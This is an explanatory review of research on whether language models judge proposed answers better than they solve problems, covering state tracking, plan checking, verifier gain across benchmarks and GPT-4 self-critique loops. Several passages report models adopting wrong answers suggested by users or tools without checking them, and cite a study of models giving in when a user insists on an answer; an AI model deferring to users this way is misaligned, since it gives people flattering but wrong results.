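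Feng and colleagues argue that a transformer can check a whole deduction at once, but their argument works only because each inference can be checked locally. State tracking is harder to do all at once because each step may need the result of the previous one.

### Plans that counting can check

In the planning problems that Sarrof and colleagues study, a situation is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A problem has a starting situation and a goal, and a plan is a series of actions. The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. In one example, a robot carries balls between rooms and needs a charged battery to lift a heavy one. Its plan fails if it tries to lift a heavy ball with a flat battery, or if every action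 is possible but one ball ends up in the wrong room.

A simpler example is a bag of coloured balls. One action adds balls of a given colour, and another removes all balls of that colour. Under strict rules, a player may add red only when the bag has no red balls and remove red only when it has some. Additions and removals of red then have to alternate, so a judge can use the sum

$$\text{red at the start (1 or 0)} + \text{additions of red} - \text{removals of red}.$$

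The result is 1 if the bag contains red balls and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the rest of the plan. The judge can make the same count up to any point in the plan, so it can test the preconditions as well as the goal. If the plan breaks a rule, every count before the first violation is still correct, so the judge can detect that violation.

Sarrof and colleagues call a family of problems "well-formed" if every effect of an action changes something whenever the action is possible. Counting suits a transformer because its attention mechanism, which lets each position in a text use information from earlier ones, can average over the whole plan at once. Counting is also enough if actions only make facts true, because a fact then holds if it was true at the start or any action has made it true.

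Many standard puzzle families are well-formed, including 70% of those in one track of a 2023 planning competition. Blocksworld is also well-formed under its usual rules, because the hand must be empty before it picks up a block.

### When the judge has to find the last change

Under looser rules, a player could add red when it is already in the bag or remove it when it isn't, with no effect. The sequence "add, remove, add" would then leave red in the bag, while "add, add, remove" would leave none. Both contain two additions and one removal, so the judge can't tell them apart by counting and has to find the last action that affected red. STRIPS, the standard way of writing planning problems, allows redundant actions like these.

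Theorists study this difficulty in a language called FlipFlop, the set of all strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *e* in which the last letter other than *e* is *b*. If *b* adds red to the bag, *a* removes it and *e* does something unrelated, a string belongs to the language when red is in the bag at the end. In the formal model of transformers that Sarrof and colleagues use, an attention step can count across the whole plan or compare positions that are a limited distance apart. But the last action on red can be any distance back, and researchers had already proved that no fixed combination of such steps recognises FlipFlop at every length.

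An action can also have different effects in different situations. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light on a five-by-five grid switches that light and its neighbours between on and off. A light's final state depends on whether the number of presses that affect it is odd or even, so one more such press anywhere in the plan reverses it. Telling odd counts from even ones at every length, a problem known as parity, is also impossible in this formal model.

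These negative results apply only to some STRIPS problems and some problems with conditional effects, and they can depend on how the puzzle is written. Sarrof and colleagues rewrote Lights Out with a separate action for every combination of lights, such as "press the corner light when it is on and both neighbours are off". The rewritten puzzle needs 512 kinds of action, but it is well-formed because each action now specifies which lights it turns on and which it turns off. The person or program writing the plan has to track the state and include it in the answer, so the judge only has to count.

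Long sums also contain a FlipFlop problem. In 4997 + 3005, the thousands column needs a carry that starts in the units, because the two columns in between each add up to 9 and pass on any carry they receive. A solver that works on all columns at once has to find the nearest column to the right that doesn't add up to 9, however far away it is. A judge that already has the answer, 8002, can compare neighbouring columns. In the thousands, 4 + 3 is 7 but the answer has 8, so a carry must have come in. In the hundreds, 9 + 0 is 9 but the answer has 0, so a carry must have gone out, and the two columns agree. The judge performs as many additions as the solver, so the search view predicts no gap, but the judge never has to look beyond neighbouring columns.

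### What the trained networks did

To test their theory, Sarrof and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to judge plans of 11 to 100 actions, then tested them on plans of up to 200. Half of the plans were valid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On coloured-ball plans of 181 to 200 actions, the longest tested, the networks were right 99.3% of the time under the strict rules and 63.5% under the relaxed ones. At the training lengths, they were nearly perfect under both sets of rules (leaving out one relaxed-rule run that failed to learn the task), so the relaxed-rule networks had learned a method that worked only for short plans. On Lights Out, the networks stayed at chance on the original version, even at lengths seen in training, but were nearly perfect at all lengths on the rewritten version.

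A conventional program checks the strict and relaxed versions in the same way, with one pass through the plan, so the amount of checking can't explain the difference. Familiarity can't explain it either, because the networks had seen only the puzzles they trained on.

The theory covers only what a transformer learns from short examples, not what it could do with ideal settings. An earlier proof shows that a restricted type of transformer can, in principle, check any STRIPS plan with a fixed set of objects, but ordinary training on short plans apparently doesn't produce that solution. The theorems don't cover making plans, so they can't establish a gap between judging and solving by themselves.

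Most importantly, they don't cover a model that writes a chain of thought. Such a judge can write down the situation after each action and read it before the next, so it no longer has to find a distant change or remember whether a count was odd. Rezaee and colleagues tested this by describing three people in a line who repeatedly swap places, then asking whether one stood to the left or right of another. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B was right 52% of the time when it answered immediately, about the same as if it had guessed, and 84% of the time with a chain of thought. GPT-4o was nearly perfect either way.

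A written record can still contain errors. A judge that makes each update correctly 99.9% of the time has an 82% chance of getting through 200 actions without a mistake. At 99% accuracy per update, the chance is 13%.

### Four levels of state tracking

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) places such problems on a scale, using changes to variables in a computer program:

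1. A variable receives a value once and keeps it.
2. A new value can replace the old one, as when *x* is set to 4 and later to 2. Only the last assignment matters.
3. The new value depends on the old one, as when a program adds 5 to *x*. Every change matters.
4. Variables can exchange values, so following one of them means knowing which others it has swapped with.

FlipFlop is the basic building block of the second level, and parity belongs to the third. The strict version of the coloured balls is in an easier part of the second level, where counting is enough.

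The levels also differ in how much a mistake affects the final result. At the second level, a later assignment usually overwrites a value that was misread earlier. At the third and fourth, changing the value at almost any step can change the result. The paper calls this sensitivity, and finds that samples of ordinary Python code include many programs at both extremes.

The accompanying test, StateBench, contains sequences of 8 to 64,000 assignments and varies the level while keeping the number of variables and the positions of the assignments fixed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the first two levels. On the third and fourth, they did no better than guessing once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The largest models have therefore largely overcome the difficulty that Sarrof and colleagues' small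 networks had with the relaxed coloured balls, but they still struggle with long problems in which every change matters.

These models had to produce the final state, so the test measured solving. Judging a proposed final state would probably be no easier, because the judge would have to follow the changes itself before it had anything to compare that state with.

StateBench also offers some support for the familiarity view. Each sequence comes in six formats, and the open models did much better when a sequence looked like an existing long-text test than when it described changes to spreadsheet cells. The operations were identical, so the wording must have made the difference.

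### Whether models keep a record as they read

A model may give the right final state without having tracked the situation along the way. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put, remove or move objects. The text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity at that last word.

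If the model had kept a full record while reading, a probe should have been able to find every object's location. In CodeLlama-13B, it located fewer than 30% of the objects mentioned in the text, where guessing would give about 12%. But another probe could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box that the sentence asked about, against 50% for guessing. The model seems to wait for the question and then collect the relevant information from the whole text at once. (A simple probe could miss a record stored in a more complicated form.)

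This works well if the order of events doesn't matter. Removal is harder to handle. Tang and colleagues found that models attach a general mark to the removed object, which makes it less likely as an answer. The mark isn't tied to a particular box, so it could mislead the model if the object later appears somewhere else. The researchers predicted several kinds of mistakes from this mechanism, confirmed them in tests, and partly corrected them by cancelling the mark.

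The models in this study didn't write out any reasoning. Without written reasoning, checking a plan is harder for a judge than answering one question about a box, because the judge has to check each precondition against the situation at a different moment.

### Cheap tests and the errors they miss

Many checks fall between a complete inspection and solving the problem again. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, classify such checks by how much work they take and by the share of wrong answers they catch. They call these checks "certificates", although in complexity theory a certificate is the evidence that accompanies an answer. Every right answer passes such a check, but some wrong answers may pass as well.

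For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. The last digits alone show that the answer must end in 7, which rules out 138 but not 137. If this test removed nine-tenths of the wrong answers from a solver that is right 60% of the time, 94% of the remaining answers would be right. If the solver's mistakes tended to preserve the last digit, and the test removed only half of the wrong answers, 75% of the remaining answers would be right.

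| Task | Cheap test | Cost | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and products | Last digit | Arithmetic on last digits | Those off by a multiple of 10 |
| Word problems | Plausible size | One comparison | Any wrong number of plausible size |
| Linear equations with one solution | Substituting the answer | One substitution | None |
| 3-SAT (a logic puzzle) | Testing every condition | One pass over the conditions | None |
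| Physical systems | Sign of the answer | One comparison | Wrong values with the right sign |
| Matching DNA strand | Length and number of each letter | One pass over the sequence | The right letters in the wrong order |
| DNA reading frames | Start, length and end | A few comparisons | Those that fail only a longer scan |

Kawada and Kellis tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, measuring solving and judging in separate conversations. When judging an answer required solving the problem again, the models judged about as badly as they solved. On electrical networks, 11 of the models found the right currents at most 14% of the time, and as judges they accepted at most 30% of the right answers. They typically recalculated the currents, made a mistake, and rejected the correct answer because it differed from theirs. The other model, Gemma-4-31B, solved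 82% of the networks and was also the best judge.

Kawada and Kellis report that five models could tell valid DNA reading frames from invalid ones, but only one of the five, Gemma-4-31B, was clearly better than guessing. A reading frame is a stretch of DNA that begins with a start signal, continues in groups of three letters, and ends with a stop signal. When the models had to find one themselves, their success rates were 0% to 2%. The five counted as able to judge because they accepted at least 30% of the valid candidates and rejected at least 30% of the invalid ones, a standard that a coin toss would meet. The average of the two rates ranged from 45% to 64% across the five models, with Gemma-4-31B the highest, and guessing would give 50%.

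The same calculation gives higher scores for the task of writing the matching DNA strand, which pairs with a given strand and is read in the opposite direction. A judge can check the answer one letter at a time. Eleven of the 12 models solved this task less than 20% of the time. The seven that met the 30% standard as judges scored between 57% and 71%. This fits the view that local checks are easier, since checking a reading frame requires the judge to keep track of the groups of three letters over a long stretch. But the difference is modest, and the tasks also differ in other ways.

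3-SAT is harder to explain on this view. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause, a group of three conditions, has at least one condition satisfied. Each clause is a local check, and 11 models had average scores between 67% and 100% for judging single clauses. But when the models had to judge a whole assignment in one word, ten of the 12 did no better than chance. A transformer can in theory perform all these local checks at once, but evidently most of these models hadn't learned to.

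Models appeared to do better when they wrote out their working, and 11 of them then rejected at least 90% of the wrong assignments. But that test contained no right assignments, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

### Judging an answer and then using it

Kawada and Kellis also had models solve a problem after a user or a software tool had suggested an answer. In 3-SAT, the models adopted wrong suggested assignments 93% to 100% of the time, even when the same model had rejected those assignments as a judge. Qwen3-32B adopted every wrong assignment suggested to it, although it had rejected all of them when asked to judge them.

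The models judged and used the suggestions in separate conversations, so they weren't ignoring a verdict they had just given. A simpler explanation is that they didn't check a suggestion unless asked to. In the physics and DNA tasks, ten of the 12 models wrote a median of at most 33 tokens of working before adopting or replacing a suggested answer, although they could have written 4,096. Gemma-4-31B wrote more. On electrical networks, it adopted 45% of wrong suggestions when its working was in the shortest third by length and 21% when its working was in the longest third.

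Lack of effort isn't the whole explanation, because a model can contain the result of a check without using it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe could detect with 84% accuracy whether a suggested number had the correct last digit, but strengthening or weakening this signal inside the model barely changed its answer. The same intervention did change the answers of Gemma-4-E4B, where the signal was slightly harder to read.

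The timing of the verdict mattered too. Llama-3.1-8B called 58 of 60 suggested numbers correct before answering but only 29 of them afterward, when its verdicts closely followed whichever answer it had given. Asking a model to judge an answer right after producing its own may therefore show little more than which answer it chose.

If a separate program discards every answer that a judge rejects, the verdict takes effect whatever the model would have done with the answer. The difference between checking an answer and using it matters when one model has to notice unprompted that a suggestion is bad and act accordingly.

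### Predictions about operations

This view covers only judging, so predicting a gap between judging and solving also requires an account of how hard the task is to solve. The table uses the search view's account, except for sums, where the difference between solving and judging lies in finding the carries.

| Task | What the check requires | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku grids and graph colouring | Many local checks | Large |
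| Plans in well-formed puzzles | Counting | Large, even for long plans |
| Plans with redundant or switching actions | Finding the last change, or telling odd from even | Shrinks as plans get longer |
| Long sums | Comparing neighbouring columns | Positive if the model answers immediately |
| Single facts | Recalling the fact | None |
| Mathematical answers with no cheap test | Solving the problem again | Little or none |
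| Programs, judged by reading | Following variables as they change | Small when many changes affect the result |

Renaming the actions in a puzzle should make little difference, because the counts and the order of events stay the same. Rewriting the puzzle so that each action includes the situation it starts from should help the judge, even if the new actions look strange. The search view predicts no improvement, since the solver still faces the same choices, and the familiarity view predicts that strange actions make judging worse.

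A chain of thought should help most when the check involves tracking state. Without a chain of thought, a judge should also miss more errors when the related events are further apart. For example, if a robot picks up a ball when its gripper is already full, the judge should usually notice the error if the gripper was filled in the previous action, and miss it more often if the gripper was filled 60 actions earlier.

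## What comparisons across many benchmarks show

Lu and colleagues tested the same 37 models on nine benchmarks, with one prompt for solving and one for judging. This makes the gaps between judging and solving easier to compare across tasks than they are in separate experiments, which use different models, prompts and scores.

### Nine benchmarks under one procedure

The models belonged to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They wrote a chain of thought both when solving and when judging. The comparison of tasks covers the 21 models that were trained beyond predicting text. Its results are separated by whether a model judged its own answers, answers from its own family, or answers from other families.

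| Benchmark | Task | Form of the answer | Judging compared with solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | Making every clause of a logic puzzle true | Any valid assignment | Better |
| Sudoku | Filling 12 empty cells | Any valid grid | Better |
| GSM8K | School word problems | A number | Better |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | A whole number | Better |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiplying two 4-by-4 tables of numbers | A table of numbers | Worse |
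| CSQA | Everyday common sense | One of five options | Worse |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | One of four options | Worse |
| MMLU (STEM) | Exam questions in science and mathematics | One of four options | Worse |
| MMLU (social sciences) | Exam questions in social science | One of four options | Worse |

Benchmarks that were easy to solve were also easy to judge, but the nine benchmarks fell into two groups (last column). At a given solving accuracy, the models judged more accurately on four benchmarks (the two puzzles and the two sets of word problems and competition questions) than on the other five. Verifier gain was also higher for these four in all three settings.

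Solving accuracy did not predict the gain from self-verification, which was small on every benchmark. When the judge was a different model, the gain tended to be larger on benchmarks that were easier to solve. AIME was an exception, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is because some models were trained on similar problems.

Nine benchmarks are a small sample for these conclusions. A correlation across nine points has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also noticed the two groups in their results before looking for an explanation, so those results could not have refuted the grouping.

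### Whether search explains the two groups

Lu and colleagues use the search view to explain the two puzzles. They write that matrix multiplication offers no shortcut for checking, although one does exist for a judge that knows it. On the knowledge benchmarks, judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

The puzzles in the experiment were too small for this explanation to apply. Each Sudoku grid had 69 of its 81 digits filled in, so a player could usually find the other 12 by elimination. The 3SAT puzzles had between two and eight clauses. A random assignment makes any one clause true seven times out of eight, so it solves a five-clause puzzle about half the time. Such puzzles required little searching, so a solver that fails on them has probably misread or miscopied something.

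The puzzle results better fit the view that whether models judge better than they solve depends on the work that checking requires, because checking individual rows or clauses can expose such mistakes. The models Kawada and Kellis tested mostly failed to judge 3SAT assignments when they had to answer in a single word, whereas Lu and colleagues let their judges write out the clauses one by one.

Neither view explains the gap between judging and solving as easily on the two mathematics benchmarks. If judging an answer means deriving it again, both views predict little or no gap. The gap makes sense if many of the problems allow an easier check, such as substituting the answer into the problem's conditions, but the experiment did not record how the judges checked answers.

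The label "factual" is also uncertain. MMLU (STEM) includes mathematics questions, and *Variation in Verification* uses the hardest part of GPQA to test reasoning because those questions take several steps. If one study can count a question as recall and another can count it as reasoning, low gains on such questions are weak evidence about recall.

### Multiple choice as another explanation

Of the nine benchmarks, only the four that test knowledge are multiple choice. Their low gains could therefore come from the format of the answers instead of the content.

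The model in the earlier example is right on 60% of its attempts and judges by solving again, so it accepts 36 of the 60 right answers in every 100. Its verifier gain depends on how often its wrong answers coincide, even when what it knows stays the same. If they never coincide, it accepts no wrong answers, and the gain is 40 points. With four options, wrong answers often coincide. If they spread evenly over the three wrong options, the model also accepts about five wrong answers, and the gain falls to 27 points. If they all fall on one tempting option, it accepts 16 wrong answers, and the gain is only 9 points.

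*Variation in Verification* reports a more extreme case. Judges did worse than guessing on hard reasoning questions, some of which had only three possible answers. If a judge always solves a three-option question wrongly and accepts only answers that match its own, it rejects every right answer. It also accepts half of the wrong ones, because a wrong solver picks the same one of the two wrong options half the time. Its success rates are then 0% on right answers and 50% on wrong ones, an average of 25%, where guessing would average 50%. With ten options the average would be 44%, and with free-form answers it would be 50% if the judge's and solver's wrong answers never matched.

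Multiple choice also changes the solver's task. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that picking an option means telling a right answer from wrong ones. The solver has therefore already done some judging, so judging its answer afterwards can add less.

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, to find out how much the options reveal about the answer. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. Removing the options from a set of GPQA questions lowered the scores of the models they tested by over 20%.

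They also had one model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer difficult mathematics problems with and without multiple-choice options. It scored much higher with options, and in 85% of the cases where the two results differed, it picked the right option but could not produce the right answer without them. In a third version, the model judged each option separately and passed only if it judged all of them correctly. It passed on about 50% of the problems, close to the 52% it solved without options, but it sometimes judged every option correctly on a problem it couldn't solve and sometimes misjudged an option on one it could. Agreement between these two results was only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

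The format cannot explain all the results. Matrix products are free-form answers that can be wrong in a huge number of ways, yet that benchmark fell into the group with low gains. It is the only one of the nine for which the work needed to check an answer predicts a small gap and the format predicts a large one, and the first prediction was correct. But one benchmark is not enough to determine how much of the result for the other four came from their format.

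A fairer test would ask factual questions without options. Deleting the options is not enough, because many questions make sense only with them. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for this reason. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also studied self-verification on multiple-choice questions, using two benchmarks, and warns that its results may not carry over to free-form answers.

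### Difficulty and the strength of the solver

*Variation in Verification* makes comparisons within subjects as well as between them. Fifteen models, all open except GPT-4o, attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, 64 times each. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it. Each model then judged worked solutions from every model, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones where possible.

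Judges accepted more right answers on easier problems in all three subjects, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no consistent trend as problems got harder. Case studies suggest that the judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected right answers that differed from their own wrong ones. Another model read a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts and found a solving mistake in 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems.

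The solver's strength, by contrast, had a small effect on how well right answers were judged and a large effect on how well wrong ones were. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every solver sometimes got wrong, so the gap didn't arise because the solvers failed on different problems. Weaker solvers more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic errors or gave no final answer. Stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

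More recent models show the same effect. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged individual steps in solutions to hard math problems. All three found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, and it was the weakest solver of the three.

Wrong programs from strong solvers are also more likely to pass conventional tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the original tests for a set of programming problems with more thorough tests. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between solving accuracy and the share of wrong programs that passed was 0.97. Persuasive writing can't explain this, because the tests only run the programs.

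For reward models, which give each answer a score instead of a verdict, the effect may depend mostly on where the passing score is set. Iyengar compared 19 reward models and found that, with the same passing score for both solvers, 16 passed more wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. When he set a separate passing score for each solver, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine of the 19 still passed more wrong answers from the larger model, which is what chance would give. The larger model had received higher scores for right and wrong answers alike. This comparison covers just two solvers, and a judge that answers only yes or no has no passing score to adjust.

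Because of these effects, filtering by a judge can help a weaker solver more than a stronger one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points less accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. GPT-4o could remove more of the smaller model's mistakes because they were easier to detect.

### When a more capable judge helps

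Averaged over all problems in *Variation in Verification*, models that solved more also judged better. How strongly the two abilities were related depended on difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's own solving accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard mathematics problems, judging levelled off. In one difficulty range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both scored about 70% as judges.
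- On the easiest problems, solving accuracy stopped distinguishing the judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, yet their judging scores differed by about 10 points.

The last result shows that a model can know the right answer and still judge badly, which Oh and colleagues also found in their trivia experiments. Some judges accept a wrong conclusion because the argument for it is plausible, even when they could have solved the problem themselves.

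An expensive judge is a poor investment for very easy or very hard problems. GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B gave similarly small improvements on both, because the easy problems left little to correct and both judges were unreliable on the hard ones.

Difficulty also complicates the comparison between benchmarks, because a judge can raise verifier gain just by accepting more answers to easy questions. Iyengar found that how often eight judges of GPQA answers accepted right and wrong answers varied with the difficulty of the question. He used error rates averaged over all questions to predict that, with 16 candidate answers per question, replacing a single verdict with a majority of nine would raise accuracy by 7.3 points, but the actual rise was 3.3 points.

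Verifier gain may be too high for the same reason on benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions, such as AIME, where the problems in each contest get harder from first to last. Lu and colleagues checked their measure against real resampling, with up to ten attempts per question, and found that it predicted which of 144 pairs of solver and judge would improve most. But they averaged each pair's results over the benchmarks, which could hide an exaggerated gain on some of them.

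### The same task with a different judge

Several results count against the search view's prediction that tasks rank in roughly the same order for every model.

Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the solver and judge came from different model families, and the smallest when a model judged its own solutions. Among 12 models, judges accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Stronger models were also more likely to accept mistakes from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept mistakes from other families. Training on reasoning made this difference larger. A benchmark can therefore look hard to judge because the study paired similar models.

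In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), a single solver, Llama 3.3 70B, answered each question 100 times, and different judges chose among its answers. The strongest judge, Weaver, combined the verdicts and scores of 33 models, giving more weight to those it estimated to be more accurate. Of the four benchmarks, MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics problems, and the other three are normally multiple choice.

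| Way of choosing the answer | MATH-500 | GPQA (hardest part) | MMLU (college) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Self-verification | 78.1% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| One leading reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Weaver (33 models) | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| Perfect judge | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

Self-verification changed accuracy by less than one point on all four benchmarks, mathematics included. The single reward model added almost nothing in mathematics and about 7 points on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which is the reverse of the order that Lu and colleagues found. Weaver also gained most on GPQA, though the solver had more room to improve there. As a share of the improvement that a perfect judge would have made, Weaver's gains were about 75% in mathematics, 77% on GPQA and 92% on the two versions of MMLU. (Saad-Falcon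 and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" for the part that remained out of reach, so in their usage a better judge makes the gap smaller.)

This is evidence that a judge can be useful on knowledge questions. A judge that is a different model from the solver may have learned facts that the solver hasn't, or may make different mistakes. The result is weaker evidence about whether a single model judges facts better than it recalls them, because most of the judges were different models from the solver.

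The result for GPQA also depends on the setup. Iyengar used data released by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that had an older Llama solver and a larger set of GPQA questions. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave about 43% accuracy, less than the 46% to 49% from a single verdict by one of eight judges. In mathematics, choosing by the same score worked well, with 86% to 93% accuracy.

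The tasks fell in yet another order when ranked by how much they gained from repeated judging. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so taking the majority of nine verdicts was no better than using one. On GPQA the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the majority verdict raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers. Mathematics can therefore be easier for a single judge and still benefit less from combining several judges' verdicts.

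Judges also differ in which tasks they judge well. In *VerifierBench*, models write programs that check the work of AI agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks third of 19 models on coding tasks but fifteenth on tasks that require checking the state of the agent's environment. On average, the models' programs accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when checking an agent's calls to software tools, but 27.7% when checking the environment's state. This fits the view that state tracking makes judging harder, but the groups of tasks came from different sources and differed in other ways.

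The view that judging depends on what a model has learned can explain why tasks rank differently with different judges, but it predicted none of these rankings in advance. How much work checking takes better explains Lu and colleagues' results on puzzles and matrix products. The solver's strength and its similarity to the judge also affect how many mistakes the check catches.

To separate these influences, researchers would have to vary the check while keeping everything else the same. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of whether models give in when a user insists on an answer, takes this approach. It measures how much work it takes to check each claim, instead of each task. In its logic puzzles, that work is roughly the smallest number of clues needed to refute the claim. The study includes twelve pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair use the same puzzle and clues, but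 one needs a deeper check. The subject, wording and format stay almost constant within a pair, which was not true of any two benchmarks in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

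## Plans and puzzles that a simple program can check

In graph colouring and planning, a short program can check any proposed answer without error, so researchers know which answers a model has misjudged. If answers that are easy for a program to check are also easier for a language model to judge, the effect should be clearest on these problems.

Stechly and colleagues doubted that it would help and tested GPT-4 on four puzzles, with 100 problems each. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 6 × 4 × 1 × 1. The other puzzles were colouring small graphs, Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld, the version with unfamiliar names.

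### GPT-4 as its own critic

GPT-4 first proposed an answer. In response to a separate prompt, it then judged whether the answer was right and, if not, explained what was wrong. If GPT-4 approved the answer, the loop stopped. Otherwise, the next prompt included the criticism and every earlier attempt, and GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times.

For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a sound checker, a conventional program that never accepts a wrong answer. In different versions of the loop, the checker reported only that the answer was wrong, identified the first error, or listed every error. They also tried plain resampling, in which they gave GPT-4 the original question repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until an answer passed the checker.

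| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 judges its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound checker, yes or no only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound checker, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound checker, all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Resampling, up to 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
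| Resampling, up to 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Judging its own answers made GPT-4 less accurate on three of the four puzzles. In graph colouring, its accuracy fell from 16% to 2%, which means it threw away most of the correct colourings it had found at the first attempt. With yes-or-no feedback from a sound checker, it reached 38%.

Resampling kept most of the benefit of the sound checker, so the criticism seems to have contributed little. Blocksworld was an exception: naming the first error raised accuracy to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. Taking the most common of 15 answers barely changed the scores, so extra attempts helped only when something reliable chose among them.

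*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, tested the loop on Blocksworld alone. Accuracy was 40% with one attempt, 55% when GPT-4 judged its own plans, and 88% with a sound checker. GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 correct final plans and 38 of the 45 incorrect ones.

The false positive rate of 84% is misleadingly high because the researchers counted only the last plan from each loop. A loop ended as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the count leaves out the wrong plans that GPT-4 had already rejected.

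### The judge's errors, puzzle by puzzle

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge outside the loop. For each problem they collected a correct answer, several kinds of wrong answer they had made themselves, and an answer from GPT-4. This gave 4,100 answers for the Game of 24 and 500 for each of the other puzzles.

In graph colouring, 118 of the 500 answers were right. GPT-4 accepted 5 of these and 25 of the 382 wrong ones, so 5 of the 30 colourings it accepted (17%) were right. Colourings picked at random would have been right 24% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts were still 72% accurate, because it rejected almost everything and most of the colourings were wrong, but rejecting all 500 would have been 76% accurate.

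The same calculation gives very different results for the other puzzles. The last column shows the results when GPT-4 was told to write a chain of thought before its verdict.

| Puzzle | Share of all answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | The same, with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 25% | 816 of 1,029 | 320 of 3,071 | 72% | 99% |
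| Graph colouring | 24% | 5 of 118 | 25 of 382 | 17% | 53% |
| Blocksworld | 31% | 131 of 155 | 64 of 345 | 67% | 82% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 21% | 3 of 103 | 2 of 397 | 60% | 68% |

Filtering by GPT-4's verdicts would have raised the share of right answers by 47 points in the Game of 24 and lowered it by 7 points in graph colouring. The usual summary of this paper, that self-verification failed, hides this difference. (The 60% for Mystery Blocksworld means little, because GPT-4 accepted only five plans.)

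The paper's Blocksworld counts are inconsistent. Its 24 false rejections and 64 false acceptances imply 412 correct verdicts out of 500, but it reports 359, which is 53 fewer. GPT-4 accepted exactly 53 of its own correct plans, so the total may have left these out. The appendix's breakdown by plan type gives 49 false acceptances instead of 64, which would raise the share of accepted plans that are correct from 67% to 73%. On either count, GPT-4 was a useful judge of these plans.

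### Why a useful judge still ruined the loop

GPT-4 judged Game of 24 answers well, but self-critique lowered its accuracy from 5% to 3%. Much of the reason is that its first attempts were so rarely right. Out of 1,000 first attempts, about 50 would be right and 950 wrong. At the error rates in the table, GPT-4 would accept 40 of the right answers and 99 of the wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers would be right.

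GPT-4 was also worse at spotting its own mistakes than the ones the researchers had made. The paper's counts imply that in the Game of 24 it accepted 25 of its own 71 wrong expressions (35%), compared with 10% of the researchers'. In Blocksworld, according to the appendix, it accepted 38% of its own wrong plans and 11% of the researchers'. If GPT-4 accepted 35% of wrong answers in the Game of 24, only about 11% of the answers it accepted would be right. The rest of the shortfall may come from the retries, because each new attempt followed a growing record of failed answers and unreliable criticism.

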